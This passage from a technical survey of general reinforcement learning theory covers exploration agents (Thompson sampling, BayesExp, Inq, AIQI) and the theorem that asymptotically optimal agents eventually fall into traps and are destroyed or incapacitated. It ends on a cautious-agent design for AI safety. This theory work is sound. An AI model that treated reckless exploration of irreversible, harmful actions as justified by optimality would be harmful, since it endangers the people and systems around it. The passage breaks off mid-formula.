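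That use is in game theory. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) considers several agents playing a game whose rules they don't know. Each player's environment consists of the game and all the other players. The theorem applies only if this environment is in the player's class, a requirement that AIXI fails in a world that contains another AIXI. Wyeth and colleagues construct a class that includes such environments. They use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

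If every player uses Thompson sampling over this class, then for any ε > 0, each player's policy is within ε of the best response to the others with probability approaching 1. In the limit the players are close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing policy alone. The best response is defined relative to the history the players have already produced together, so the theorem also holds when they have done one another irreversible harm.

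### From optimality to sublinear regret

Regret compares the agent with a rival that has acted well since step 1, so a shrinking gap is not enough to keep regret low. Leike and colleagues prove that it is enough in a recoverable environment, where even the worst early behaviour eventually makes almost no difference to the best achievable value. Their theorem applies to any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean in the environment. It concludes that regret is sublinear if the discount also meets three conditions:

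- every step has a positive weight;
- the weights never increase;
- the effective horizon grows more slowly than t, for every tolerance.

The proof compares the agent with the rival at some late step t. Because the environment is recoverable, an optimal policy could on average get nearly as much from the agent's situation as from the rival's. Because the agent is asymptotically optimal, it gets nearly all of that. So the agent's expected discounted reward from step t on is at most slightly lower than the rival's. Suppose the difference is below ε at every step from $t_0$ onwards. A lemma then turns these discounted comparisons into a bound on undiscounted regret:

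$$R_T \le t_0 + \varepsilon\,(T - t_0 + 1) + \frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,H_T(\varepsilon).$$

The first term allows for losing everything before $t_0$, and the second for losing ε per step afterwards. The third covers the end of the period, where the rival may collect rewards early by giving up rewards after T, which regret does not count. In a bandit with γ = 0.99, ε = 0.05 and $t_0$ = 10,000, the bound for a million steps is about 59,800, or 0.06 per step. A smaller ε can bring this closer to zero, but may require a much later $t_0$. For any fixed ε, the bound divided by T goes to ε as T grows, and ε can be arbitrarily small, so average regret must go to zero. But the theorem does not specify $t_0$, which may differ for every environment in the class.

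Each condition on the discount rules out a way for the agent to lose reward without lowering its value. If every second step has weight zero, an agent in a bandit can pull a lever that gives no reward on those steps and still have optimal value, even though its regret is T/2. Positive weights that fluctuate cause a similar problem. Suppose every even step has only a thousandth of the weight that a smooth discount would give it. The optimal policy will then give up a reward of 1 at an even step to gain 0.01 at the odd step before it, every time it can.

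If the horizon grows in proportion to time, the last term in the bound is too large. For example, with the weights 1/(k(k+1)) and a tolerance of 0.05, the horizon is 19T, which makes the bound worse than the trivial bound of T. Leike and colleagues warn that a policy may then infinitely often spend a constant fraction of its horizon exploring, each time adding regret proportional to the total it has accumulated so far.

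Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment perfectly can have linear regret. The agent that takes a reward of 1 for 300 steps and 0 ever after, instead of 1/2 for ever, is following the optimal policy for γ = 0.99. Its gap is always zero, but its regret is linear. Leike and colleagues therefore call the recoverability assumption necessary. It is necessary in the sense that the theorem would be false without it, but some environments that are not recoverable still allow sublinear regret. On the plateau with the ten-step climb, for example, the optimal policy under geometric discounting stays away from the edge and has no regret.

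Geometric discounting meets the three conditions, but its constant horizon makes recoverability hard to satisfy. With the weights $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, which also meet the conditions, every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable, so Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in all of them.

The converse of the theorem is false. The agent that pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is not optimal in mean, but its regret grows only like log T. It loses 20 units in its first million steps and 30 in its first billion. Rare mistakes at predictable times hardly affect total regret, but they violate optimality in mean, which requires the expected gap to be small at every late step.

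### A button and a thousand levers

In an environment that is not recoverable, Thompson sampling can behave disastrously and still satisfy the theorem's guarantee. The following illustration is not from the literature. An agent has a safe action that gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, and a button that it can press once. It assigns 1% probability to the hypothesis that pressing the button leads to a reward of 1 for ever, and 99% to the hypothesis that it leads to 0 for ever. The safe action reveals nothing about the button, so these probabilities stay the same until the agent presses it.

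A Bayes-optimal agent compares an expected reward of 0.01 with one of 0.9 and never presses. A Thompson sampling agent draws the favourable hypothesis with probability 1% at each draw, and the optimal policy for that hypothesis presses at once. The chance that the agent has pressed within n draws is

$$1 - 0.99^n,$$

which is 63% for n = 100 and 95% for n = 300. If a plan lasts 299 steps and a step lasts a second, 300 draws take about 25 hours. The agent is certain to press in the end, and 99 times out of 100, by its own beliefs, this ruins it.

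Averaged over the two hypotheses, the Thompson sampling agent eventually loses 0.891 per step compared with an agent that knows which hypothesis is true, while the Bayes-optimal agent loses 0.001. Yet the Thompson sampling agent is asymptotically optimal, because its gap is zero under either hypothesis once it has pressed the button. The Bayes-optimal agent is not, because its gap stays at 0.1 forever if the button is good.

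The chance that the agent presses the button depends only on the probability that pressing is the best action, not on how much better or worse pressing might be. If the safe action gave 0.999, a good button could add only 0.001 per step, but the agent would press it just as often.

An agent that avoids this cannot be asymptotically optimal in both environments, however cleverly it explores. As Leike puts it, an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap because it might contain hidden treasure. Cohen and colleagues later proved a far more general version.

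A second example, from Leike and colleagues, has no traps. Each bandit has n + 1 levers. The first always gives a reward of 1 − ε, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give 0. The n possible bandits differ only in which lever gives 1. Under geometric discounting, if ε is less than (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first lever forever, because it would lose more reward by searching than it would gain from the extra ε. Thompson sampling never pulls the first lever, since it is not the best lever in any bandit. It tries the other levers until it finds the best one, which takes about n/2 attempts on average.

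Over n steps, Thompson sampling therefore has a regret of about n/2, while the Bayes-optimal agent has a regret of εn. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.005 and n = 1,000, these regrets are about 500 and 5. These figures count only one pull per wrong lever. An agent that follows each plan for a full horizon, even after the first pull shows that the lever is wrong, has far more regret.

In the bandit, Thompson sampling stops losing once it has found the right lever, while the Bayes-optimal agent goes on losing 0.005 per step. Their total losses are equal after about 100,000 steps, and Thompson sampling is ahead from then on. In the button example, the loss is permanent and grows with time.

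The prior can make Thompson sampling much more cautious. Leike and colleagues point out that if the class contains the Bayes mixture as a candidate environment, the designer can give it a prior weight close to 1. This weight never changes, because the mixture makes the same predictions as the agent. Whenever the agent draws the mixture, it acts Bayes-optimally. In the button example, a weight of 99% on the mixture reduces the chance of pressing from 1 in 100 per draw to 1 in 10,000. The agent still presses eventually, but it needs about 30,000 draws, instead of 300, to reach a 95% chance of having pressed.

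### Tests that the agent never runs

An agent using Thompson sampling only takes actions that are optimal in some environment it considers possible. It therefore avoids exploring regions that are bad in all of those environments, but it also ignores actions whose only use is to provide information. Leike and colleagues report an example by Lattimore and Szepesvári of a bandit with related levers, where the most efficient way to learn is to pull levers that are clearly not the best, which Thompson sampling almost never does. Leike and colleagues also say that theorists had largely overlooked this weakness because it does not arise in ordinary bandits or in MDPs with a separate entry for each state.

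The consequences are worse when there is a trap. One version of Heaven or Hell includes a noisy test that is right two times out of three. An agent that knew the environment would not need the test, so the optimal policy for either candidate environment skips it and takes the action that is safe in that candidate. Thompson sampling always follows one of these two policies, so with equal prior weights, its first action sends it to Hell half the time. With γ = 0.99, taking the test once before acting would have raised its expected value from 0.5 to 0.66.

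## Agents that explore for information or at random

Thompson sampling skips tests that are useful only for the information they provide. The agents BayesExp and Inq instead explore by following the plan they expect to learn most from. AIQI, a more recent agent, occasionally takes a random action. All three have been proved to be asymptotically optimal or something close to it.

### Measuring what an agent expects to learn

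Suppose an agent has history h and assigns weight w(ν | h) to each environment ν. Further experience h′ then changes these weights. The *information gain* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new weights and the old ones:

$$\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid hh') \ln \frac{w(\nu \mid hh')}{w(\nu \mid h)}.$$

The information gain is zero if the weights stay the same and positive otherwise. In the version of Heaven or Hell with a noisy test, one test moves the weights from 1/2 each to 2/3 and 1/3, a gain of 0.057. Learning for certain which environment is real would give a gain of ln 2, or 0.69.

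An agent can predict how far its beliefs will move on average, though not in which direction. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter used this in 2013 to define a knowledge-seeking agent, which maximises expected information gain and ignores reward. Leike explains that it improves on an older design, which seeks observations it cannot predict and so is distracted by noise in random environments. Static on a screen, for example, is always unpredictable, but an agent that already knows the static is random learns nothing by watching it.

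A knowledge-seeking agent values tests but not safety. In Heaven or Hell, either irreversible action has an information gain of 0.69, about twelve times that of the test, because the next reward reveals which environment the agent is in. The two actions are equally informative, so the agent has no reason to prefer the safe one, even after a thousand tests have indicated which one that is.

*Exploration Potential* (2016) criticises several explicit exploration strategies for spending as much effort on parts of the environment where little reward is available as on parts where there is a lot. The paper proposes a measure based on how uncertain the agent is about the values of optimal policies, so facts with no bearing on reward do not count.

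### Why the exploration fades

BayesExp and Inq both need to explore forever without exploring too much. Their proofs both rely on the fact that a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount of information to gain.

To see this, divide the agent's life into separate stretches. If ν is the true environment, the expected information gain of a stretch is the average logarithm of the factor by which the weight of ν grows. Over successive stretches the factors multiply, so their logarithms add up. The weight of ν starts at w(ν) and can never exceed 1, so the sum is at most ln(1/w(ν)). Averaging over the prior gives

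$$\text{total expected gain} \;\le\; \sum_\nu w(\nu)\ln\frac{1}{w(\nu)},$$

and the right-hand side is the entropy of the prior.

With two equally likely environments, the entropy is 0.69, so an agent that explores only when it expects to gain at least 0.01 expects to start at most 69 bursts of exploration in its whole life. This expectation is an average over environments, weighted by the agent's beliefs. In the true environment μ, the bound is larger by a factor of 1/w(μ), here 2, because μ is only one of the environments in the average.

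The argument fails if the prior has infinite entropy, which can happen when the class is infinite. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by giving each computable environment a weight proportional to $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K}$, where K is the length of the shortest program for it and ε is a small positive number. The ε makes the weights of complicated environments shrink fast enough for the entropy to be finite.

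### BayesExp

BayesExp, which Lattimore devised and Leike later revised, is a Bayes-optimal agent with bursts of knowledge-seeking. At each decision, the agent computes the highest information gain it could expect over the next effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, it follows the knowledge-seeking policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal action and checks again. The threshold falls towards zero, so even a small expected gain is eventually enough to trigger a burst.

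BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon never shrinks and $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grows more slowly than $t$. Because the agent can gain only a limited amount of information, it has started at most a constant times $1/\varepsilon_t$ bursts of exploration by step $t$, and each has lasted at most $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps. The second condition therefore makes the total time spent exploring a negligible fraction of the first $t$ steps as $t$ grows. Outside the bursts, the agent has little left to learn about any plan, so its Bayes-optimal action is close to truly optimal.

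The threshold $\varepsilon_t$ must not fall too fast. With γ = 0.99 and $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$, the ratio $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ is 69% of t at step one million and about 1% of t at step ten billion. With $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, the ratio always exceeds t.

Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, prove that carefully combining a Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring one keeps the worst-case number of badly suboptimal steps as low as any algorithm can, for a very general class of environments.

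BayesExp is deterministic, so by the 2011 impossibility theorem it cannot be strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Each burst commits the agent to exploring for a whole horizon, and the agent's value drops whenever a burst begins.

### Inq

Cohen and colleagues' agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner or Inq, avoids these drops by never committing itself. It considers "expeditions" of every length. An m-step expedition is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain from the point where it starts. At each step, Inq considers starting a new expedition of each length m and continuing any that would have started k steps ago, for every k below m. It takes the action that a given expedition prescribes with probability

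$$\rho(m,k) = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta V^{\mathrm{IG}}\right\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the information gain that the expedition promised at its start and η is a constant that the designer chooses. With the remaining probability Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action. The first term in the minimum only keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1.

Inq makes a new random decision at every step, so it completes an m-step expedition only if m separate decisions favour that expedition. For a 29-step expedition, the chance is at most about $10^{-128}$, unless other choices happen to lead to the same actions. Exploration is therefore extremely slow, but deciding again at each step keeps the gap small, as it does for the coin-tossing policy in the up/down environment.

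The proof has to show that exploration dies out and that, by then, Inq has learned enough.

For a new expedition of length m, the chance that Inq completes it is at least $\rho^m$, and ρ is at most η times the promised gain. So $\rho^{m+1}$ is at most η times the information that Inq can expect to collect by completing it. The total information is finite, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \rho_t^{\,m+1}\right] \le \frac{m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)},$$

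where Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior. With η = 1 and two equally likely environments, the bound for one-step expeditions is 1.39, so ρ can exceed 0.1 at no more than 139 steps on average. With probability 1, then, the chance of following an expedition goes to zero for every length, and so does the total chance of exploring.

Inq's chance of exploring can go to zero only if even the most informative expedition of each length would give it almost no new information. No other plan of that length would give it more, so Inq's predictions become accurate for all of them, including plans it has never carried out. The Bayes-optimal action is then nearly optimal, and Inq nearly always takes it. For example, if the total chance of exploring is 0.0001 per step, Inq has about a 97% chance of following the Bayes-optimal policy for a full horizon of 299 steps.

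The argument requires a bounded horizon, which geometric discounting provides. Inq's predictions become accurate for plans of any fixed length, but not necessarily for plans that keep getting longer. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

They also tested approximations of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling that plan six steps ahead, in grids where one cell dispenses a reward three times out of four. On a 10 × 10 grid, the three did about equally well. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling, probably because a Thompson sampling agent often draws an environment whose dispenser lies beyond its six-step horizon. It then moves at random, while the other two always have a reason to visit new cells.

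Neither information-seeking agent is careful with the button from the previous section, which leads to a reward of 0 for ever with 99% probability. By the agent's own beliefs, pressing it has an expected information gain of 0.056. BayesExp with the threshold $1/\sqrt{t}$ starts a burst at step 319 and is certain to have pressed by about step 600. Inq with η = 1 presses with a probability of at least 5.6% at each step, so the chance that it has pressed within 52 steps is at least 95%. Thompson sampling needed about 90,000 steps to reach 95%. (These figures are not from the literature.)

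### Rare events and optimism

Much simpler rules work in bandits and MDPs. A common one, *ε-greedy*, is to take the action that looks best except for an occasional random one. Cohen and colleagues explain why this can fail in general environments if the rate of random actions falls like 1/t. Suppose a door is open only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent explores at step $2^n$ with probability $2^{-n}$, so on average it explores at only one of these steps in its entire life, and there is a 29% chance that it never does. Slowing the decline to 1/ln t doesn't help if the door is open only at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, because the agent will still explore at only finitely many of them. For any rate that falls to zero on a fixed schedule, some recurring events are so rare that the agent will explore during only finitely many of them.

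Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 agent starts its bursts of exploration at a rate of 1/t and can miss the door in the same way. Weak optimality permits this under geometric discounting, because the door only affects the optimal value during the last few hundred steps before it opens. Inq has no fixed schedule, and its chance of exploring rises again whenever it expects to learn from a new opportunity.

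Another approach is optimism. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) presents it as a source of systematic exploration for agents that can keep only a limited number of hypotheses. The simplest case is a finite class of deterministic environments. Among the environments consistent with its history, the agent picks the one with the highest achievable value and follows the optimal policy for it until an observation contradicts it. If no contradiction occurs within an effective horizon, the agent has received the value it expected, which is at least as high as the best achievable in the true environment. The agent can therefore behave badly only during the last horizon before a contradiction. With ten environments, γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.05, that is at most 9 × 299 = 2,691 steps.

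This reasoning does not extend to the class of all computable environments, because that class always contains an environment that fits the agent's observations so far and gives high rewards for a plan the agent has not yet tried. Optimism is also the least cautious strategy, since an optimistic agent presses the button at step 1, however unlikely the button is to be good.

### AIQI predicts its own returns

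The agents discussed so far all maintain models of the environment. Kim and Lee describe AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction) as the first agent without such a model to have a proof of near-optimality in general environments. For each available action, AIQI predicts its own *return*, the discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps if it takes that action now and then acts as usual. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a constant probability τ it picks an action uniformly at random.

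AIQI's predictions come from a Bayesian mixture over *return-predictors* rather than environments. A return-predictor is a rule that gives the probability of each possible return after each history and action. AIQI rounds returns down to multiples of 1/M, so only finitely many returns are possible.

AIQI doesn't know the return from a step until H steps later, so it rotates through N separate mixtures, where N is at least H. If N is 1,000, the mixture it uses at step 5,000 has learned from the returns from steps 4,000, 3,000 and so on, all of which are complete by then.

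A policy is *strongly asymptotically ε-optimal* if, with probability 1, its gap eventually stays below any number greater than ε. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI meets this standard for any chosen ε > 0, under geometric discounting, if

$$\tau \le \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10}, \qquad M \ge \frac{10}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}, \qquad N \ge H + \log_\gamma\frac{\varepsilon}{5},$$

and if H is an effective horizon for a tolerance of at most ε(1−γ)/10. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this means a random action at most once in 10,000 steps, returns rounded to 0.0001 or finer, H = 917 and N = 1,307.

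The proof starts from the fact that predictions about AIQI's own behaviour become accurate, as they do for any Bayesian learner whose class contains the truth. Because AIQI sometimes acts at random, it can follow any plan, and it takes any given sequence of L actions with probability at least $(\tau/|A|)^L$, where |A| is the number of available actions. An error in the predicted return that occurs only along some untried plan would therefore also appear, though much smaller, as an error in the predictions about AIQI's own behaviour.

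Once its predictions are accurate, AIQI nearly always takes the action that is best given how it will behave afterwards. Since it does the same at every later step, its choices together come close to the best plan. The gap between its value and the optimal value at one step is at most γ times the expected gap at the next step, plus the loss from the current choice. Applying this bound repeatedly over L steps gives a total gap of at most ε. One fifth of ε covers everything after L steps, and the other four fifths cover rounding, rewards beyond H, random actions and remaining prediction errors, with one fifth for each. Random actions reduce the value by at most 2τ per step, or 2τ/(1−γ) over the discounted future. Keeping this reduction to at most ε/5 requires τ ≤ ε(1−γ)/10.

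Because of the dilution, with four actions and the figures above, the proof requires the error about AIQI's own behaviour to fall to about $10^{-1800}$, and it does not establish when that happens.

### What AIQI has to assume

The theorem requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that the class of return-predictors must include the correct one for AIQI itself in the true environment. This is circular, because AIQI's returns depend on its policy, its policy on its predictions, and its predictions on the class. Kim and Lee resolve the circularity with the reflective oracle that Wyeth and colleagues use for games. The class then consists of all return-predictors that a program with access to the oracle can estimate. It includes the correct predictor for AIQI, provided such a program can also estimate the environment. AIXI does not need this step, since it predicts only the environment.

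The theorem extends to other discounts whose weights shrink at least as fast as a geometric sequence. This excludes $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, the discount that makes weakly communicating environments with finitely many states recoverable. A fixed rate of random actions rules out sublinear regret in any case. In a bandit with four levers, only one of which gives a reward, an agent with τ = 0.0001 loses 0.000075 per step forever.

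Kim and Lee also apply their proof to Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI learns one model of the environment and another of its own policy, and uses both to choose the action with the highest estimated value. The original proof of its optimality relied on assumptions that Wyeth criticised as unjustified. Kim and Lee prove asymptotic ε-optimality without those assumptions, provided that Self-AIXI also takes random actions at a fixed rate and that its class of policies includes its own.

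AIQI is also asymptotically ε-optimal in the Bayes mixture ξ, so its value under a Bayesian prior eventually comes within ε of the best possible. Kim and Lee describe this as approximating Bayes-optimality. However, the comparison starts from AIQI's own history, which a Bayes-optimal agent might have avoided.

Kim and Lee call a policy *self-optimizing* if its gap goes to zero on histories produced by some other policy. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy is self-optimizing for a given class and source of histories, then AIXI is too. AIQI lacks this property and may fail where another policy succeeds, because it learns how well actions turned out for the policy that took them.

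Kim and Lee's counterexample is a task that repeats every H steps. Performing action 1 at all H steps earns a reward of 1 at the end. Starting with action 1 and then deviating earns nothing, and starting with any other action earns a small guaranteed reward, say 0.3. AIQI learns from the histories of a policy that completes the sequence only 15% of the time after starting it. In those histories, starting with action 1 is worth 0.15 on average, less than 0.3, so AIQI chooses another action even though it could have completed the sequence itself. An agent with a model of the environment would work out that performing action 1 throughout earns 1.

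### A fixed rate beside a trap

The following calculation is not Kim and Lee's. Suppose AIQI works at a spot where one of its four actions is fatal and the best action earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, τ is at most 0.0001. At that rate, AIQI takes the fatal action at random with probability 0.0001/4 = 0.000025 on each visit. The chance that it has done so within n visits is

$$1 - (1 - 0.000025)^n,$$

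which is about 92% for n = 100,000. If AIQI stays at the spot and a step takes one second, that is 28 hours.

At this spot, AIQI may correctly predict that the action leads to a return of zero and still take it, because its random choices ignore its predictions. The guarantee also allows this. Over the next 299 steps, the chance of an accident is about 0.7%, and the risk lowers AIQI's value by about 0.0025, far less than the permitted 0.1. The agent is well within its tolerance until the accident, and once it is in the trap its gap is zero.

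A smaller ε only delays the accident. With ε = 0.001, the chance of an accident reaches the same 92% after ten million visits. Staying away from the edge is more effective. If AIQI can earn as much one step further back, it takes two random actions in a row to kill it, which happens about once in 1.6 billion steps, or 51 years. AIQI has a reason to stay back, because the returns it predicts include the effects of its own random actions. But some work can only be done next to the edge. In experiments with a computable approximation of AIQI, Kim and Lee kept the rate of random actions at or above 0.01, and at a rate of 0.01 the chance reaches 92% after 1,000 visits.

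### The agents compared

Every result below assumes that the agent's class contains the truth, which for AIQI means the correct return-predictor.

| Agent | Environments | Discount | Asymptotic optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 agent | all deterministic computable environments | geometric | weak |
| Optimistic agents | finite and compact classes | geometric | at least weak; strong in finite deterministic classes |
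| Thompson sampling | any countable class | any | in mean |
| BayesExp | any countable class, with a finite-entropy prior | horizon never shrinks and grows more slowly than t | weak |
| Inq | any countable class, with a finite-entropy prior | bounded horizon | strong |
| AIQI | any class for which it has a grain of truth | geometric or faster | strong, to within ε |
| Self-AIXI with random actions | any countable class, if its class of policies includes its own | geometric | strong, to within ε |

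## Why enough exploration ends in destruction or incapacitation

A Thompson sampling agent eventually presses a button that it believes is 99% likely to ruin it. Inq and BayesExp press it sooner, and AIQI takes a fatal action by accident if one stays available for long enough. In 2016, Leike doubted that a cleverer design could avoid this and wrote, without proof, that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. Leike credits this formulation to the philosopher Toby Ord. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues turned the idea into a theorem that, under an assumption about the world, an asymptotically optimal agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated.

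The theorem applies to an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including random ones. It relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the *No Heaven* assumption, that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum of 1. Under these conditions, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

An event here is any property of an infinite history that has a probability, so the theorem covers finding a cure for a disease as well as falling under a lorry. Cohen and colleagues focus mainly on the agent's destruction, and they call the agent *incapacitated* if that event becomes inaccessible. An agent that meets the premises therefore ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

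The theorem holds for whichever definition of "destroyed" the reader picks, and the term is deliberately left undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that observations and rewards no longer depend on what the agent does. Either definition has awkward cases, such as an agent that has arranged for a copy of itself to run on another machine. For readers who doubt that a formal definition exists, one suggestion is to use a mathematical model of the reader's own brain. The agent counts as destroyed if the model, shown the history and asked whether the agent seems destroyed, would answer yes with more than 90% probability.

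### When an event is accessible

An event is *accessible infinitely often* if there are four things:

- a plan, meaning a deterministic policy that a program can compute;
- a context, meaning a set of histories that a program can recognise, which comes up infinitely often;
- a fixed number of steps k;
- a fixed probability ε greater than zero.

Whenever the context comes up, following the plan for k steps must make the event happen with probability greater than ε.

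Suppose a warehouse robot works near a gate to a busy road. The context is "the gate is open", the plan is "drive straight ahead", k is 20 and ε is 0.001. If the gate keeps opening for ever, and the robot always has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision that destroys it when it drives out, then its destruction is accessible infinitely often. The robot doesn't need to know any of this, because a context is recognisable if some program could pick it out from the history, even if the agent has never considered that program.

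An event becomes inaccessible if no such combination exists. If the staff weld the gate shut after a year and nothing else can harm the robot, its destruction becomes inaccessible.

### Why the agent tries everything

The theorem rests on the following lemma. If a recognisable context comes up infinitely often, then for any computable plan of any fixed length, the agent will with probability 1 carry out the whole plan from that context infinitely often.

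The proof is easiest for a plan that consists of a single action.

1. Suppose that, with positive probability, the context comes up infinitely often but the agent takes the action there only n times in its whole life.
2. Construct a twin environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent has taken the action in that context n + 1 times. From then on, every reward is 1. A program can compute the twin, since it can compute the true environment, the context and the action, and can include n as a constant. The agent must therefore be asymptotically optimal in the twin too.
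3. On the histories from step 1, the agent never takes the action for the (n + 1)th time, so it never sees a difference. These histories have the same probability in both environments.
4. Each time the context comes up, the best policy in the twin takes the action and has a value of 1. The agent's value stays below 1 by some fixed margin, because of No Heaven. Its gap in the twin therefore exceeds a fixed amount infinitely often, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality.

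For example, if the robot earns 0.9 per step and never drives through the gate again, it falls short by 0.1 on every later step in the twin where the next trip leads to heaven. The same argument applies after any finite number of tries, so the agent must try infinitely often.

Step 4 needs some care if the agent randomizes its actions, because the agent's value in the twin then includes the chance that it will still take the action later. On a history where the agent never takes the action, this chance goes to zero.

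The argument extends to longer plans one step at a time. Since the agent takes the plan's first step infinitely often, "the context came up and the agent has just taken the first step" is another recognisable context that comes up infinitely often. So the agent must also take the second step there infinitely often, and so on to the end of the plan.

Lattimore and Hutter used a similar twin environment to show that no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. Randomised agents avoid this result only because they keep making long checks, and by the lemma, they must keep checking everything.

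In the formal model, even a ruined agent must keep exploring. An agent in Hell always has a gap of zero, but it can't rule out a twin environment in which one more attempt would let it escape. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, summarise the result as such agents having to eventually try every possible sequence of actions, including those that destroy them. This is accurate under the No Heaven assumption, though a destroyed agent's later actions may have no effect.

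### From repeated chances to certain destruction

If destruction stays accessible, the lemma implies that the agent carries out the dangerous plan infinitely often. Each separate attempt has more than an ε chance of destroying it, so the chance that it survives n attempts is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With ε = 0.001, this is about 5% after 3,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000. It goes to zero as n grows, so the agent cannot both survive forever and keep the opportunity.

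This calculation assumes that the agent doesn't abandon attempts that are going badly. Suppose a warning light comes on halfway through exactly those attempts that would be fatal, and the agent always turns back when it sees the light. It could then complete the plan infinitely often without harm. But "the light is on" is also a recognisable context, and it occurs infinitely often. By the lemma, the agent must at some point continue despite the light.

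Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in communicating MDPs fall into traps when the environment has them. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret, and agents that meet it still end up destroyed or incapacitated.

### Weak optimality

Cohen and colleagues prove a second theorem for weakly optimal agents, whose gap has to vanish only on average. It shows that every event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible, where "regularly" means that the relevant contexts occur at a share of steps that stays above some positive number in the long run. A gate that is open 1% of the time meets this condition, but one that opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on does not, because it is open at only 19 of the first million steps. A weakly optimal agent can ignore this second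 gate forever, since gaps at so few steps hardly affect the average.

The proof works as before for single actions, because if the agent never again took an action in a regular context, its gap in the twin would be large at a positive fraction of all steps. The proof is incomplete for longer plans. It shows that the agent takes the first step infinitely often, but possibly too rarely to count as regular, so the same argument cannot be applied to the next step. The published proof wrongly infers "only finitely often" from "not regularly" here.

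An example, which is not from the literature, shows that the hole matters. In this example, γ = 0.99, going up gives a reward of 0.995, going down gives 0, and going down twice in a row destroys the agent. The agent normally goes up. Like Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 agent, it sometimes explores in bursts of coin tosses, but it never goes down twice in a row. If it ever sees rewards that don't fit the pattern above, it switches permanently to BayesExp.

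Going down twice earns nothing on the first step and at most 1 per step after that, so the plan is worth at most 0.99, even if it leads to heaven. The agent already gets about 0.995, so the plan isn't worth starting in any twin, and the agent is weakly optimal without ever trying it. The agent is never destroyed, though destruction is always two steps away, which contradicts the theorem as stated.

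A strongly optimal agent cannot do the same, because it has to go down once infinitely often, and each time, finishing the plan would be worth 0.005 more in the twin. For weakly optimal agents, the theorem holds if we also assume that heaven at the end of the plan would be worth more than the agent's current value. With geometric discounting and a k-step plan, the agent's value must stay below $\gamma^{k-1}$ by some margin. At γ = 0.99, an agent with a value of 0.7 has to try all plans of up to 36 steps that start from a regular context.

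### Is the class of environments too large?

The class of all computable environments includes worlds where an agent receives high reward forever after going through a gate for the thousandth time. Expecting an agent to do well in every such environment seems unreasonable, and one might attribute the theorem's conclusion to this requirement.

But a much smaller class has the same effect, because the proof uses only the true environment and its twins. If an action is certain to be fatal, one twin is enough. The earlier button example has two environments, and an agent that is asymptotically optimal in both must press the button. The large class matters when each attempt carries a small risk, because it takes another twin to force each further attempt. With a finite set of twins, the agent can stop once it has refuted them all, but by then it may have taken the risk thousands of times.

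Cohen and colleagues chose the large class of environments because they want results about advanced agents in the real world, which is not a fully observable MDP with finitely many states. If the result held only for such MDPs, one could hope that better technology would reduce the problem, as it may reduce crashes of self-driving cars.

Prior knowledge is a better solution. As a child, one of the authors wondered whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. An adult knows enough physics to rule it out. Similarly, if the designers can exclude every world in which driving onto the road leads to heaven, the agent can be asymptotically optimal in the remaining class without leaving the warehouse.

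The knowledge has to be certain, though, because asymptotic optimality applies to every environment in the class regardless of its probability. Making the twin a million times less likely doesn't help, although a Bayes-optimal agent would take the probability into account. Designers also can't exclude twins they haven't thought of. They can be sure that the laws of physics won't change tomorrow without knowing whether an untested drug, machine or strategy is harmful. If they wrongly exclude a possibility, the agent may never discover that it is real.

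Ebtekar and Cohen turn the twin around. If one more try might bring the highest reward for ever, an event that has never happened before might equally bring the lowest. In their design, the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards down to −L possible. Its prior over all programs gives some weight to a world in which the first occurrence of an event E leads to −L for ever, and this weight is larger the simpler E is to describe. If K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, then

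$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

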